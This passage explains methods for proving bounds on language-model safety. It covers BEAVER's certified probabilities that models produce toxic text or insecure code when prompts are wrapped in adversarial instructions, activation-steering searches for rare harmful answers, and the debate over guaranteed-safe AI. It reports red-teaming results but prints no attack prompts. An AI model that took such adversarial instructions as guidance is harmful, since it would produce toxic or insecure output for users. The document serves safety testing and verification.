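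An answer that starts with `rm` or `chmod` is unacceptable whatever follows, so the program can subtract the full probabilities of these two beginnings, 0.12 and 0.05, at once. This lowers the upper limit to 0.83. Like α,β-CROWN, BEAVER splits a problem into cases and keeps valid bounds throughout, so a user can stop it at any time.

To get a Clopper–Pearson interval for the same prompt, one would sample answers and count the bad ones. At 95% confidence, the interval would miss the true probability of a bad answer up to one time in 20. BEAVER's bounds always hold for the probabilities the computer calculates, although another computer may round those probabilities slightly differently.

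Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with requests wrapped in adversarial instructions. They called a prompt risky if BEAVER proved that the model's answer had more than a 10% chance of breaking the requirement, and safe if it proved that the chance was at most 10%. The table shows the results for 300 prompts per task.

| Model | Weights | Toxic text: risky / safe / undecided | Insecure code: risky / safe / undecided |
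|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 billion | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Qwen3-30B | 30 billion | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

The label "safe" is lenient, since a prompt that receives it may still produce toxic text one time in ten. The undecided probability is also large. For Qwen3-4B, the lower and upper bounds on the probability of non-toxic text averaged 68% and 91%.

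The paper's headline claim is that BEAVER certifies up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as sampling, but that figure is for toxicity, and the figure for insecure code is 1.2. The comparison also used an unusual kind of sampling, which adds up the exact probabilities of the answers it draws. Each long answer is so improbable that the total grows very slowly. Counting how many sampled answers are non-toxic would have been much faster. If 3 of 10 were non-toxic, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval would run from 7% to 65%, which is enough to call the prompt risky. Ten answers of at most 32 tokens take no more than 320 runs of the model, while BEAVER used an average of 511 for Llama's toxicity prompts. BEAVER provides certainty about each prompt, but the comparison does not show that ordinary sampling would have missed these risks.

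Ordinary sampling misses very rare harms. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, point out that if none of the sampled answers is harmful, the lower Clopper–Pearson limit on the probability of harm is zero. A tester would need about three million samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million answer. Nazeri and colleagues instead search for harmful answers by shifting the model's internal activations in a direction associated with harm. They then add up the probabilities that the unmodified model assigns to the answers they find. The total is a valid lower limit on the probability of harm, no matter how the search found the answers. A lower limit can show that a prompt is dangerous, but it can't show that a prompt is safe.

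BEAVER can in principle do both, but only for short answers. The tests allowed at most 16 or 32 tokens, and the number of cases grows quickly with length. The bounds also assume that the model draws tokens from its unmodified probabilities, but many products adjust them. Models that reason at length before answering are another problem. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the reasoning of two such models and calculated bounds only for the answer that followed. Even when the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check, the final answer was provably risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other.

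To make a claim about many prompts, they combined the two methods, drawing prompts at random and running BEAVER on each. They found with 95% confidence that at least 46% of the adversarial coding prompts are risky for Llama-3.3-70B. Sampling was hardly necessary in this experiment, because each set pairs 32 or 50 requests with 100 to 200 adversarial instructions, which makes at most 10,000 prompts. At the reported speed of 300 prompts in under 25 minutes, BEAVER could check them all in about 14 hours.

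### The dispute over guarantees for advanced AI

Some researchers want guarantees for AI systems that act far more freely than an aircraft's collision-avoidance network. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a design with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm, and it need not involve analysing a language model's weights. For example, a language model could design a controller for a power grid, and the proof would concern only the controller.

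Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. He argues that the most worrying threats are too complex to model accurately, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions such a model would need. He also doubts that AI will help enough with this before it is too late.

Dickson's objection applies even to the simple case of the aircraft networks, because Bak and Tran's proof holds only under idealised assumptions, such as perfect sensors. Engineers can measure how far real flights depart from these assumptions, and a system can switch to a backup when the assumptions fail. But there are no equations for a chatbot's effect on its readers. Dickson's argument is therefore much stronger against guarantees about society than against guarantees about machines whose physics engineers understand.

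The results of 2025 and 2026 have not changed this part of the dispute. BEAVER, a program by Wadhwa and colleagues, shows that sound verification of language models is feasible for short answers to a given prompt, although they write that researchers generally consider it infeasible. But BEAVER has no world model, so it can establish how likely a text is but not what happens after somebody reads it.

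Progress in machine-written proofs has made a bigger difference. AI systems now prove open problems in mathematics and write the proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step. As with the checkable proofs in the previous section, a user needs to trust only the checker and the statement being proved. Machine-written proofs remove much of the expert labour that made formal methods expensive, and AI has started to take over the programming too, as it did for the verifier Vibecheck.

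Even a better prover can't prove a false statement, such as the claim that an unmodified language model will never produce a certain text. Some true statements may also have no short proof. If every true claim that a ReLU network has no counterexample had a short proof, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, and most theorists believe they are not. This argument concerns the worst case, and many useful networks may be easier to verify. People would still have to supply the missing measurements of the world and decide what "harmless" should mean.

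Making proofs easier to produce is therefore most useful for the ordinary software around a language model. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) provides 22 types of certificate that Lean can check. They cover a model's exchanges with other programs, such as the documents it retrieves, the format of its output and the actions it requests. The paper also includes an impossibility result about calibration when the correct answers are unknown. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

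A bank could use this approach for an AI agent that makes payments. A proof about the payment software could establish that no transfer exceeds £500 without a customer's approval, whatever prompt the agent receives and whatever it writes. Testing a sample of prompts cannot guarantee this. The agent could still send £499 to a fraudster, because the proof only covers transfers above £500.
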